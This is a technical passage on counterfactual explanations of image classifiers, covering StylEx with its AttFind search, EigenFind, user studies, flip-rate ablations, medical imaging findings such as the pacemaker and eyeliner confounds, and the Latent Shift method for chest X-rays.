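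The classification loss compares the classifier's outputs, and two pictures can get the same output for different reasons. Lang and Mosseri therefore overstate its effect when they write that it "guarantees" that the generated image will include the subtle details that matter to the classifier. If the photograph shows a bright deposit and the reconstruction shows a small haemorrhage instead, the classifier might give both a 90% probability of disease, and the classification loss would be zero. The reconstruction terms discourage such a swap, but only weakly when both features are small.

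The classifier also influences training through the appended scores. *Explaining in Style* argues that these scores make each style value depend partly on the classifier's output, which should help StyleSpace to contain more attributes that affect the decision. This is plausible, but the losses don't force the generator to use the scores. During training, the scores always belong to the photograph that the encoder has just processed, so the encoder could in principle supply the same information itself.

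Training can also look successful while the classifier contributes nothing. One of van de Geijn and colleagues' runs on handwritten digits converged and reconstructed the images, even though their classifier labelled every image as an 8. When the classifier's output never changes, the classification loss has nothing to correct and the appended scores carry no information.

Training StylEx takes considerable compute. The inventors told the replicators that training took about a week on eight GPUs, and their settings were 250,000 steps on images of 256 by 256 pixels. Each new classifier needs its own run. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) names this and the need to label attributes by hand as StylEx's two main drawbacks. Van de Geijn and colleagues also found the training unstable even on 32-pixel digits. The reconstruction loss stayed stuck for a long time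 before suddenly falling, and in some runs it never fell within 50,000 steps.

### AttFind

Once the generator is trained, AttFind looks for StyleSpace coordinates (individual style values) that change the classifier's output. It handles one class y at a time, starting with a threshold t and a set of images that the classifier assigns to y.

1. For every image I, coordinate s and direction d (up or down), change that coordinate, redraw the image as Ĩ, and record how far the logit of y drops:

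$$\Delta[I,s,d]=C_y(I)-C_y(\tilde I)$$

2. Average the drops over the images. If a coordinate lowers the logit on average in both directions, discard it.
3. Add the coordinate and direction with the largest average drop to the list.
4. Remove every image on which that change lowered the logit by more than t. The search treats these images as explained.
5. Repeat with the remaining images and coordinates until no images are left or the list has reached a set length M.

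In these formulas, C_y is a logit, not a probability. Taken literally, the published pseudocode runs until both stopping conditions hold, but the paper's text makes clear that either is enough.

Here is an example with three images, three coordinates and a threshold of 1. Each number is how much the logit drops when the coordinate is shifted in its better direction.

| Coordinate | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Mean over all three | Mean without image 1 |
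|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.80 | already chosen |
| B | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

AttFind picks A first because it has the highest mean. A lowers the logit of image 1 by 2.0, which is above the threshold, so image 1 drops out. Over the other two images, B averages 0.95 and C averages 0.50, so AttFind picks B second, which removes image 2. It picks C third, but C's effect on image 3 is 0.50, which is below the threshold, so image 3 stays unexplained.

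The removal step favours attributes that explain different images. A plain ranking by mean would have given the same order here, but adding a coordinate D with drops of 1.9, 0.1 and 0.2 shows the difference. D's mean over all three images is 0.73, which is higher than B's, so a plain ranking would put it second, even though it mostly affects image 1, which A already explains. Once image 1 is removed, D averages only 0.15, and B is chosen ahead of it.

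The search will still miss a coordinate that matters for individual pictures if its effects on different images cancel out in the average.

The first step takes most of the computing time. A 1024-pixel StyleGAN2 has 9,088 style values, so testing each in both directions would require redrawing a photograph 18,176 times. StylEx's 256-pixel generators have fewer style values, but van de Geijn and colleagues needed about a minute for one image even at 32 pixels.

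The size of the edit also matters, but the published algorithm doesn't specify it. For example, the code for CAMP-eXplain-AI's *CheXplaining in Style* (2022), a re-implementation for chest X-rays, finds the lowest and highest values of each coordinate over a sample of latent codes, then shifts the current value toward one of these extremes by 2.5 times the distance between them. If a coordinate ranges from −1 to 3 and its current value is 1, the downward edit takes it to −4 and the upward edit to 6, both far outside the sampled range. Large steps make an effect easier to measure and see, but the generator has had little or no training at such values, so it's less clear that the result is still a plausible picture.

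*Explaining in Style* notes that one can view the average drop as an estimate of an average causal effect. This is fair because AttFind changes the coordinate and scores the result, whereas the channel ranking by Wu and colleagues measures only association. However, the estimated effect includes everything the coordinate changes in the picture, so it may differ from the effect of the attribute a person later names when describing the edit.

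People name the attributes by looking at the results. In the supplement to *Explaining in Style*, the top attributes for the cat-or-dog classifier are an open mouth and dropped or pointed ears. For a classifier of healthy and sick leaves, they are the leaf's base colour and a rotten tip. The method also works with more than two classes. For a classifier of 200 bird species, the search on the Brewer's blackbird class found a black belly, black upper parts and a solid wing pattern.

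### Explaining a single photograph

AttFind's list describes a class. To explain the decision on one photograph, StylEx offers two ways of choosing attributes.

Independent selection changes each listed attribute separately, measures the effect on this photograph, and shows the few with the largest effects. These can differ a lot from the class-wide list. For perceived age, the class-wide list begins with skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and dark or white hair, but when van de Geijn and colleagues ran Independent selection on one face, the top five included neck coverage and a receding hairline.

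Subset selection looks for attributes that work together. There are 2ᵏ subsets of k attributes, too many to try them all, so the search is greedy. It applies the most influential attribute, keeps that change, adds the attribute that increases the effect most, and repeats until the classifier's decision flips. In one example from *Explaining in Style*, three changes to a sick leaf each had a small effect on the probability, but together they changed the label to "healthy".

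Such combined effects are probably common. *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) presents DiffEx, a diffusion-based alternative to StylEx. It reports that changing lip colour or eye make-up alone barely changed a perceived-age score, while changing both made the classifier rate the person as much younger. Independent selection would rank both attributes low, and subset selection could also miss the pair because its first step evaluates each attribute alone.

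### Can people see what changed?

The StylEx paper reports two user studies. In the first, people watched two animations of one attribute changing, then chose which of two further animations showed the same change. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The baseline used the top six style coordinates that Wu and colleagues' method selected from an ordinary StyleGAN2.

| Classifier | Wu and colleagues' coordinates | StylEx |
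|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 0.783 | 0.960 |
| Perceived age | 0.850 | 0.983 |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 0.910 | 0.916 |
| Cats or dogs | 0.650 | 0.933 |

The gain is largest for cats and dogs. For leaves there's practically no difference, though the baseline's leaf attributes had little effect on the classifier, and people can recognise a change even when it doesn't affect the decision.

In the second study, people described the most prominent change in one to four words. For all but one of the StylEx coordinates, the descriptions all shared a word, compared with fewer than half of the baseline's coordinates.

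Van de Geijn and colleagues repeated both studies with 30 people each, using animations from their port of the model and from the original supplement. Accuracy was 0.94 for perceived gender and 0.978 for perceived age, close to the original figures. Because the port used the original weights, this confirms that people understand the pictures but does not test whether a newly trained StylEx would produce equally clear ones. A second replication with the same title, *[Re] Explaining in Style*, retrained the system from scratch on three datasets at low resolution. With 54 participants, it found the attributes identifiable "to a certain degree".

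When people in the first replication described a coordinate that changes skin colour, 37% wrote "bright", 30% wrote "skin" and 27% wrote "light". The original supplement lists skin pigmentation as the top attribute for perceived age. Viewers of the animation couldn't agree on whether the lighting or the skin tone was changing, and a classifier that responds to lighting has a different fault from one that responds to skin tone.

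A more basic limit of both studies is that they can miss when a coordinate changes more than one attribute. A coordinate that always changes pupil size and fur colour together would easily pass the matching test, because the combination looks the same every time. The description test has the same weakness as Li and Xu's, because participants describe only the most prominent change.

StylEx finds attributes before anyone names them, whereas DiffEx starts with a list of named attributes, such as types of beard, written by a vision-language model. A diffusion model then edits each attribute into the image, and the classifier scores the result. Every edit therefore has a name, but DiffEx can't find a cue that is missing from the list, and Kazimi and colleagues acknowledge that the list may be incomplete in specialised fields.

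Kazimi and colleagues showed 35 participants bird pictures and asked them to choose the changed attribute from four options. Participants were right 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, 76.5% with StylEx and 53% with a heatmap. But only the DiffEx pictures came with the attribute's name, so the caption may account for the whole gap between the two methods. The study also compares lists of ten attributes from DiffEx with shorter lists for StylEx, counting an attribute as absent if the StylEx publication doesn't mention it. This doesn't show that StylEx would have missed the extra attributes, and the lists should differ anyway because the two teams were explaining different classifiers.

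### Flip rates with and without the classifier

Recognisable attributes are useful only if they affect the classifier's decision. To test whether they do, the StylEx researchers changed up to ten of the top attributes in each of 1,000 random images per classifier and counted how often the predicted class flipped. The classifiers were small networks with at least 95% accuracy on their own test sets.

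| Classifier | Wu and colleagues' selection, ordinary GAN | AttFind, ordinary GAN | AttFind, classifier-specific training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Wild cat species | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Cats or dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |

The first and second columns differ only in how coordinates are selected. The second and third differ in how the generator is trained, and the rows are ordered from the largest effect of the change in training to the smallest.

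For faces, nearly all the improvement comes from AttFind. Classifier-specific training adds 0.5 points for gender and 0.9 for age, and with 1,000 images the sampling error on a single figure is about one point. The ordinary face generator evidently already had controls that affect these classifiers, and searching for them by their effect was enough. Wu and colleagues' method does badly here because it was not designed to explain a classifier, so it is a fairly weak baseline.

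For leaves, AttFind adds about 44 points and the new training another 33. For wild cats, most of the gain comes from the training, which adds 48 points compared with 7 from AttFind. The researchers suggest that an ordinary GAN is likely to miss classes that differ in subtle, local features.

Cats and dogs look so different that changing ten attributes flips the classifier's decision for only a quarter of the images. Changing 40 attributes raises the rate to 94%, but with so many simultaneous changes it is hard to tell what any one of them does, and the edit gets closer to replacing the cat with a dog. Image quality also declines. The second replication found that the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, grew as the counterfactuals changed more attributes.

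The result was most dramatic for the retinal classifier, which detects diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. When the researchers trained the generator without any information from the classifier, its images all fell into a single class, "healthy", and no edit could make the disease appear or disappear. The classifier was the same in both conditions and recognised the disease in real photographs, so the 0% reflects the ordinary GAN's limited range and is not evidence that the classifier ignored visible signs of disease.

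The ablation removes the appended scores and the classification loss together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the retinal improvement. The classification loss seems the likelier cause, since it directly penalises drawing a diseased retina as a healthy one, whereas a generator can ignore an extra input. Van de Geijn and colleagues wanted to test the value of classifier-specific training but ran out of time. They had estimated that the necessary models would take at least 24 hours on one GPU, even for simple digits. The published table also gives no spread over repeated training runs, which would be useful for a method this unstable.

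### What does a high flip rate prove?

A flip shows that something in the edit was enough to change the decision, however the generator was trained. A flip rate of 100% is harder to interpret when the generator learned from the same classifier. The classification loss rewards any change to the picture that brings the score closer to its target, and AttFind then picks out the coordinates that move the score most. Both stages select for influence on the classifier without checking that the influence comes from the feature a person notices. A generator could satisfy the classification loss partly with a faint pattern that this classifier is sensitive to, much like the hidden signals researchers have found in image-to-image translation GANs. The discriminator and the reconstruction loss discourage visible oddities, but they penalize a sufficiently faint pattern very little.

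The attributes that StylEx found for retinas count against the idea that the flips come only from a hidden pattern. They include haemorrhages and exudates, which are fatty deposits and a well-known sign of the disease. But exudates could appear in the edited pictures even if the classifier doesn't use them. The discriminator compares the generator's pictures with real retinas, and diseased retinas in the training photographs tend to have exudates. If the classifier relies on another sign that usually occurs alongside exudates, the generator may have to draw both to match the classifier's score and still produce a realistic picture. If one coordinate controls both, the edit will flip the decision and the viewer will see the exudates. Kelly and colleagues make the related argument that a highly realistic image may obscure the specific evidence a classifier uses.

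Separate evidence that each retinal coordinate changes only one thing would help, but the user studies covered faces, leaves, cats and dogs. They did not include retinas or wild cats, where classifier-specific training made the biggest difference to the flip rate.

The results for faces are more convincing on this point. The generator in the middle column was trained without the classifier, so it can't have learned a signal tailored to that classifier, and AttFind still flipped 82.7% of the gender decisions and 93.0% of the age decisions. Those flips could still come from entangled attributes or from an accidental sensitivity that the search found. For a face classifier, it therefore makes sense to try AttFind on an existing generator first, which would save a week of training and remove one source of doubt about the result. For a retinal classifier, the generator has to be made able to produce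 signs of the disease, and a flip rate obtained by training the generator with the classifier's own loss needs to be checked by other means.

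## What did the StylEx approach find in medical images?

Two studies after the original StylEx work showed doctors medical images generated with StylEx-type methods. The doctors recognised many textbook signs of disease, along with less expected attributes such as a pacemaker, eyeliner and the position of the collarbones. The original StylEx user studies did not include retinas.

The experts could usually suggest why an attribute might accompany a diagnosis. Neither study established whether the classifier was responding to that attribute or to something else that changed with it.

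### Eight directions instead of 3,040 style values

CAMP-eXplain-AI's re-implementation used CheXpert, a public collection of more than 200,000 chest X-rays. The researchers trained a separate classifier and generator for each of three conditions: cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung).

At 256 by 256 pixels, AttFind has 3,040 style values to test. The researchers' faster search, EigenFind, tests eight principal directions of StyleSpace instead.

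1. Move each image's code along each direction, both ways, and record how the classifier's logit changes.
2. Average the changes over all images and rank the directions.
3. Apply the top direction to every image. If the label flips, save the result as that image's counterfactual and remove the image from the search.
4. Repeat with the next direction until no images or directions are left.

Unlike AttFind, EigenFind does not recalculate its averages after removing images, so its second direction may largely repeat the first.

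The researchers compared the two searches on 600 images per condition.

| | AttFind | EigenFind |
|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis, images explained | 94% | 94% |
| Cardiomegaly, images explained | 96% | 95% |
| Pleural effusion, images explained | 94% | 91% |
| Search time | 12 hours | 5 minutes |

An image counts as explained if the search finds an edit that flips its label. EigenFind explains almost as many images as AttFind and is 144 times faster. But EigenFind edits images along principal directions, each of which can change many style values at once, while AttFind changes one value at a time. The share of images explained doesn't measure how many visible features each edit changed.

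Radiologists at the university hospital in Munich then reviewed some of the results. They first listed the main and secondary signs of each condition. The researchers took ten X-rays that the classifier had labelled healthy, moved them along the three highest-ranked directions, and asked which signs had appeared. The radiologists found most of the main signs, and a single direction often introduced more than one.

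This is decent evidence that the edits look like disease. It is weaker evidence about the classifier, because the researchers report no comparison with latent directions that barely affected its output. A generator trained on images of diseased chests might produce signs of disease along those directions too.

### The pacemaker

In one published example, a healthy chest X-ray is altered to show cardiomegaly, and a pacemaker appears in it. CAMP-eXplain-AI takes this as a sign that "the model" has learned to associate heart disease with pacemakers, but "the model" could mean either the classifier or the generator.

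The training setup encourages the generator to learn the association. In this version of StylEx, both the generator and the discriminator receive the classifier's predicted label, so the discriminator can learn what real X-rays with that label look like. If pacemakers are more common in X-rays labelled as cardiomegaly, drawing them there will make the generator's images harder to tell from real ones, even if the classifier uses only the width of the heart.

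Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, saw something similar with no classifier guiding the edits. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a text-guided diffusion model, on CheXpert and edited X-rays by changing the caption. When they asked the model to remove cardiomegaly, the pacemaker disappeared too, while tubes and electrode stickers stayed. When they asked it to remove pleural effusion from an X-ray showing both conditions, the pacemaker stayed. They did not measure how often this happens, but their few example images show that a generator can learn the association between cardiomegaly and pacemakers from the data alone.

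A classifier can also learn to associate pacemakers with cardiomegaly. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) trained three cardiomegaly classifiers on different selections from CheXpert. Pacemakers were present in 100%, 75% or 50% of the cardiomegaly images, and the last selection was fully balanced. They then used a diffusion model to remove the pacemaker, with a mask to limit changes elsewhere. This lowered the mean confidence in cardiomegaly by 0.40 for the first classifier and 0.14 for the second, and had almost no effect on the third.

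Adding a pacemaker, as in the Munich example, had a smaller effect, raising the confidence by 0.26, 0.03 and 0.02 respectively. So even a classifier trained on fairly skewed data might barely respond to an added pacemaker, and if the Munich classifier was like the second of these, the wider heart probably caused most of the change in its confidence. Weng and colleagues warn that their own generator may also have learned false associations and changed signs of disease along with the pacemaker. Still, they varied the classifier's training data and found that its response varied too, which a single counterfactual picture cannot show.

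### Eight prediction tasks at Google

In the larger study, *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024) applied StylEx to eight classifiers. Some of these predict things that doctors are not trained to see in the images.

The table gives each classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. HbA1c measures long-term blood sugar.

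| Image | Prediction | AUC | Attributes found | Reviewed in detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the eye | Cataract | 0.873 | 4 | 2 |
| Front of the eye | HbA1c of 9% or more | 0.702 | 3 | 2 |
| Front of the eye | Low haemoglobin | 0.791 | 5 | 2 |
| Retina | Self-reported sex | 0.939 | 6 | 1 |
| Retina | Smoker | 0.708 | 3 | 1 |
| Retina | High systolic blood pressure | 0.778 | 4 | 1 |
| Chest X-ray | Abnormal | 0.969 | 8 | 3 |
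| Chest X-ray | Self-reported Black race | 0.961 | 9 | 3 |

Lang and colleagues say they chose classifiers with an AUC above roughly 0.8 to be sure that each had learned something worth explaining, but two of the eight have AUCs close to 0.7.

The workflow has four stages: train the classifier, train StylEx using it, search for attributes, and show them to a panel of experts. Training StylEx at 512 by 512 pixels took eight days on four of Google's TPU chips.

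The search differed slightly from AttFind. It began with 5,952 style values and discarded the first 2,048, which tended to produce coarse and often unrealistic changes. It moved each remaining value up and down by four standard deviations and counted the images on which the predicted probability changed by more than 0.15. An attribute passed if its effects were consistent in direction and exceeded that threshold on enough images, usually about 10% of images in both classes or 20% in one. The researchers adjusted the percentage by hand for each classifier.

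For most tasks, the researchers also trained the classifier to predict sex and whether the person was over 60. They could then check whether an attribute that raised the predicted risk of disease also changed the predicted sex or age.

### How the panel worked

*Interdisciplinary Expertise to Advance Equitable Explainable AI* (Bennett, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) describes the panel, whose nine members included AI researchers, a radiologist, an ophthalmologist, a specialist in how people use medical devices, and two social scientists with training in epidemiology.

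The clinicians first watched animations of each attribute and described what changed. The social scientists and the device specialist then read the clinicians' notes and suggested other explanations, such as who gets screened or how staff take the pictures. Finally, the whole panel discussed the evidence and put each attribute into one of four categories: known, known but needing further statistical work, new, or probably confounded. An association is confounded when something else, such as age, is related to both the attribute and the diagnosis.

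The panel reviewed in detail 15 of the 42 attributes that passed the filter, and these were not a representative sample. One expert in each field chose them, partly because they were clear and partly because the change looked physiologically plausible. This is reasonable when time is short, but it favours attributes that doctors recognise. The number of sensible attributes among the 15 is therefore weak evidence of how often the classifiers use sensible cues. Discarding the coarse style values could also bias the selection, since a classifier may rely on coarse cues too.

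### Known signs

Many of the reviewed attributes were familiar. Spokes of cloudiness in the lens raised the predicted probability of cataract, less visible blood vessels on the white of the eye raised that of low haemoglobin, and an enlarged left ventricle raised that of an abnormal chest X-ray.

In a Google blog post about the study, Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) call such findings positive controls, meaning results that a working method should produce. These findings show that the method can find and display real signs of disease. But the generator could have drawn the cloudy spokes, like the exudates in the retinal images, even if the classifier ignored them.

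Even a known association can be hard to interpret. The blog post lists the association between smoking and wider retinal veins among the positive controls, but Bennett and colleagues put it in the category that needs further statistical work. Smokers are also more likely to have cardiovascular disease, which can itself affect the veins.

### Eyeliner, age and the angle of the X-ray

The best-known confounded attribute is eyeliner. Thicker, denser eyeliner raised the predicted probabilities of low haemoglobin and of the person being female. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier was using make-up as a clue to sex.

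That is plausible, but the same pattern could occur if the classifier ignored eyeliner, because the edit might also alter the lashes or the shape of the lid, and the classifier might infer sex from those. Painting eyeliner onto real photographs with ordinary editing software would be a fairly simple way to test this.

Another attribute, a thicker corneal arcus, lowered the predicted probability of high HbA1c. The arcus is a pale ring around the iris that becomes more common with age. HbA1c also tends to rise with age, so the clinicians had expected a thicker arcus to raise the probability. The photographs came from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remained may have been unusually healthy. Lang and colleagues checked how HbA1c and rates of eye disease varied with age in the data and found support for this explanation.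 If it is right, the association comes from how patients were selected, and a classifier that learned it could do badly in a clinic that keeps its sickest patients.

Two chest X-ray attributes may reflect how the picture was taken. In the standard view, the patient stands and the beam passes from back to front. Patients who are too ill to stand often have a portable X-ray in bed, with the beam passing from front to back. Darker images raised the predicted probability of an abnormality, perhaps because exposure varies more in portable X-rays. (The study calls these images overexposed in its results but refers to underexposure in its abstract.)

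The other attribute was the height of the collarbones, which usually appear higher in the bedside view. Higher collarbones lowered the predicted probability that the patient was Black. The panel had expected the reverse, because Black patients in the United States have higher rates of hospitalisation. But in this dataset, the bedside view was less common in Black patients' images (68.9%) than in White patients' images (75.9%), which fits the effect.

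The difference is small, however. A classifier that used only the view would distinguish Black from White patients with an AUC of about 0.54, compared with 0.961 for the actual classifier on the slightly different task of separating Black patients from everyone else. The view can explain only a little of that performance, and the classifier may respond to collarbone height for some other reason.

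*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) tested this kind of shortcut directly by training pleural effusion classifiers on data with ten levels of association between the view and the disease. It then used a generator to change the view in each test image and compared the classifier's predictions before and after, with a random edit made without a generator as a control. The test showed that classifiers relied on the view, which accuracy figures had not revealed. Like the pacemaker experiment, this method starts with a cue that researchers have already named, so it can check a suspicion prompted by StylEx results but would not have identified the collarbones by itself.

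### Possible discoveries

Lang and colleagues also hoped to find signs of disease unknown to doctors. Their main candidate is a paler eyelid margin, which raised the predicted probability of high HbA1c. The oil glands in the eyelid are more often diseased in people with diabetes, so there may be a physiological link. The panel also listed medication, irritants and make-up as possible causes. The classifier that produced this attribute had the lowest AUC of the eight.

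In retinal photographs, more visible vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina, raised the predicted probability that the person was male. Earlier research had suggested the opposite. The panel suspected that men and women in this dataset differed in short-sightedness or eye pigmentation.

The panel was especially careful with an attribute that made bones stand out more and raised the predicted probability of Black race. Denser bones are one possible reason, and some studies have found that average bone density differs between racial groups. But nutrition, environment and other unmeasured factors could cause such a difference, and the panel declined to treat it as biological.

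A counterfactual cannot confirm any of these as a medical discovery. Researchers would need to measure the attribute in real patients and test whether it predicts the condition after accounting for age, sex and other causes. Bennett and colleagues say every hypothesis from the panel still needs this kind of quantitative check.

### Limits and later work

Lang and colleagues say that their method does not establish causes and that they did not design it to explain individual predictions in a clinic. The experts sometimes saw an image change but could not describe or explain the change. Large edits could look unrealistic. StyleGAN needs a lot of data and works best on standardised images, so the method would probably work less well on skin photographs taken at different distances and against different backgrounds.

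Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted StylEx to prostate MRI scans in *ProjectedEx*. They found the original's images poor for this purpose and added an encoder that works at several scales. ProjectedEx had a lower Fréchet Inception Distance than a re-implementation of StylEx for all four classifiers they tried, with the smallest drop from 149 to 145 and the largest from 178 to 118. Its images were more realistic by this measure, but that does not show that the classifiers use the attributes it found. Three of the four classifiers were also less than 65% accurate at separating low-risk from high-risk cancers, so they may have learned little for the method to explain.

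Other researchers have moved to diffusion models. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* presents one such method, MoPaDi, for microscope images of tumours. In one experiment, the researchers edited images of colorectal cancer to change the predicted probability of a genetic feature called microsatellite instability. The predictions of three independently trained classifiers all shifted in the intended direction, so it is unlikely that the edits worked only through a hidden signal specific to one classifier. But if the generator had simply drawn the typical appearance of such tumours, the other classifiers would probably have agreed too, whichever features the original classifier used.

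## How does Latent Shift explain a chest X-ray classifier?

StylEx needs days of GAN training for every classifier it explains. In *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021) wanted a method that was simple to implement and worked with classifiers already in use. Latent Shift therefore uses a plain autoencoder, trained separately from the classifier and without a discriminator. The later software package, *latentshift*, also offers a VQGAN, which is an autoencoder trained with a discriminator.

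In the original study, the explanations made two radiologists slightly more confident in the classifier's correct predictions. The study did not show that the explanations helped the radiologists catch the classifier's mistakes, and it did not establish whether the classifier responds to the visible changes.

### One gradient, one line

Write E for the encoder, D for the decoder and f for the classifier's prediction of one finding, such as an enlarged heart. The encoder turns the X-ray x into a latent code z = E(x). Latent Shift then computes

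$$z_\lambda = z+\lambda\,\frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z},\qquad x'_\lambda = D(z_\lambda)$$

The gradient in the first equation gives, for each number in the code, the rate at which the prediction rises as that number increases. Shifting the code along the gradient with a positive λ should exaggerate whatever the classifier uses as evidence of the finding, and a negative λ should remove it. The second equation decodes the shifted code into an image. Here λ is a step size, whereas in Wachter and colleagues' objective it was a weight.

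For small steps, with g for the gradient,

$$f(D(z_\lambda))\approx f(D(z))+\lambda\lVert g\rVert^2$$

Suppose the squared length of g is 0.001. Setting λ to −10 then lowers the prediction by about 0.01, and if the slope stayed the same, setting λ to −300 would lower it by 0.30. But the slope changes along the way because the decoder and classifier are nonlinear, so finding the effect of a large step requires decoding the picture and running the classifier on it.

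The gradient is different for every X-ray, so Latent Shift has no fixed latent direction like the ones in GANSpace or GANalyze, and each result explains one prediction. But it calculates the gradient only once per X-ray and then moves in a straight line. Other methods recalculate it after every step. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gives the repeated update, with G for the generator and η for a small step size:

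$$z\leftarrow z+\eta\,\nabla_z f(G(z))$$

This continues until the prediction reaches its target. It can keep making progress where a straight line would stall, so it should reach the target on more images. However, the path can bend, so the sequence might first show fluid around the lung disappearing and then the heart changing. A straight line applies the same change to the code throughout, which should make the sequence easier to read.

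Latent Shift also has no term that penalises distance from the original image. The edit stays small only because the search for λ stops.

### From a search to an animation

The search starts at λ = 0, where the picture is the unedited reconstruction. Each step lowers λ by 10, decodes the new code and scores the picture. The search stops when the prediction starts to rise again or has fallen by more than 0.5, or when λ reaches −1,000.

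Those are the limits in the paper's appendix. The main text describes a narrower range, with λ chosen so that the prediction falls by 30% and rises by 5%. Neither range requires the predicted class to flip, so a flip rate would be of little use for evaluating this method. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) later applied Latent Shift to faces and aimed for a drop of 0.6 in the prediction, because just crossing the decision threshold did not always change the picture enough.

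The program decodes a series of latent codes between the two limits and joins the images into a short looping video, the "gif" in the paper's title. Cohen and colleagues observed that X-ray findings were clearest when the video removed them, whereas earlier work had mostly exaggerated them.

To compare the method with ordinary heatmaps, they also turned each series into a single map, which they call latentshift-max. For each pixel p, it records the largest difference between any picture in the series and the reconstruction:

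$$M(p)=\max_{\lambda}\,\lvert x'_\lambda(p)-x'_0(p)\rvert$$

The comparison is with the reconstruction, so details the autoencoder had already lost do not show up as changes. Averaging instead of taking the maximum gave maps that were hard to tell apart.

The map loses much of what makes the video useful. If the edit shrinks a heart, the strip just inside its old border turns from bright to dark, while the middle of the heart stays bright in every picture. The map therefore shows a thin strip but not whether the heart grew or shrank. One of the radiologists later remarked that the classifier often seemed to rely on the boundary of an abnormality rather than the abnormality itself. That may be true, but subtracting pictures of a growing or shrinking object would give the same impression.

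### What changes with the autoencoder, and what with the classifier

Cohen and colleagues trained autoencoders with latent codes of different lengths and used each to explain the same classifier's predictions of cardiomegaly. With a long code, the edits produced scattered spots around the heart that did not look like a change in the disease. With a shorter code, the heart visibly grew and shrank, but when the code was too short, the reconstruction lost small structures such as the ribs. They chose a code of 4,608 numbers, about an eleventh of the 50,176 pixels in the classifier's input.

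The classifier was the same throughout, so the autoencoder determined whether the explanation showed the heart shrinking or some spots changing. Cohen and colleagues picked the length mainly by looking at the results, and they acknowledge that they tuned the autoencoder to represent the findings they planned to study. This makes the pictures readable, but an autoencoder chosen because it resizes hearts smoothly will tend to explain a cardiomegaly prediction by resizing the heart. The spots might have been closer to what the classifier was using, or they might have been meaningless, and we cannot tell which from this experiment.

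Overlap with regions marked by experts did not settle the choice either. The main text says that longer codes gave better overlap even though their pictures looked worse, but the appendix, which plots results for ten X-rays, reports no strong trend. Overlap also fell late in training while the reconstructions were still improving.

Cohen and colleagues also did the reverse and kept one autoencoder while changing the classifier. They used three existing classifiers, all built on the DenseNet-121 network:

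- XRV-all, trained on seven collections of chest X-rays.
- XRV-mimic_ch, trained on only one of those collections.
- A classifier from the JF Healthcare group, which had once led the public ranking for the CheXpert dataset.

In one example of cardiomegaly, the edits for JF Healthcare's classifier mostly changed the right side of the patient's heart, while those for XRV-all changed both sides. Both sets of edits used the same autoencoder, so the difference must come from the classifiers. The maps also changed quickly when Cohen and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights. These findings are good evidence that the pictures carry some information about the classifier. But two classifiers can produce different pictures even if neither picture accurately shows what its classifier uses.

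### Overlap with expert markings

The researchers then measured how well the maps matched regions that experts had marked. They used intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. To make the comparison fair, they kept only the brightest pixels of each map, matching the number of pixels in the expert's region.

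The table shows the average over 80 X-rays per finding for XRV-all. The other three methods produce heatmaps based on the gradient of the prediction with respect to the pixels.

| Finding | AUC | Input gradient | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Latent Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Lung opacity | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
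| Effusion | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Mass | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Atelectasis | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Latent Shift does about as well as the heatmaps. When the map and the expert's region are the same size, an IoU of 0.33 means that about half of the map's pixels fall inside the expert's region, and an IoU of 0.02 means that about 4% do. For JF Healthcare's classifier, the plain input gradient scored higher than Latent Shift on cardiomegaly (0.45 versus 0.35).

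Large findings have an advantage on this measure. Pixels chosen at random would score about 0.11 if the expert's box covered a fifth of the image, but only 0.01 if it covered a fiftieth.

A more serious problem is that the classifier may not be using the disease the experts marked. XRV-all predicts pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) fairly well, yet none of the maps highlight it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the classifier may rely on a spurious feature or on another disease that occurs alongside pneumothorax, or that the experts' markings may be wrong. If the classifier does rely on a spurious feature, even a perfectly accurate map would score close to zero.

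High overlap is just as hard to interpret, as a more recent experiment illustrates. In *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025) took a pretrained chest X-ray autoencoder from the same software library and found directions in its latent space without using any X-ray classifier. For each radiological finding, they fitted a boundary, as InterFaceGAN does, between the codes of 250 X-rays labelled with the finding and 250 without it. The labels came from radiology reports. They repeated this four times and averaged the resulting directions.

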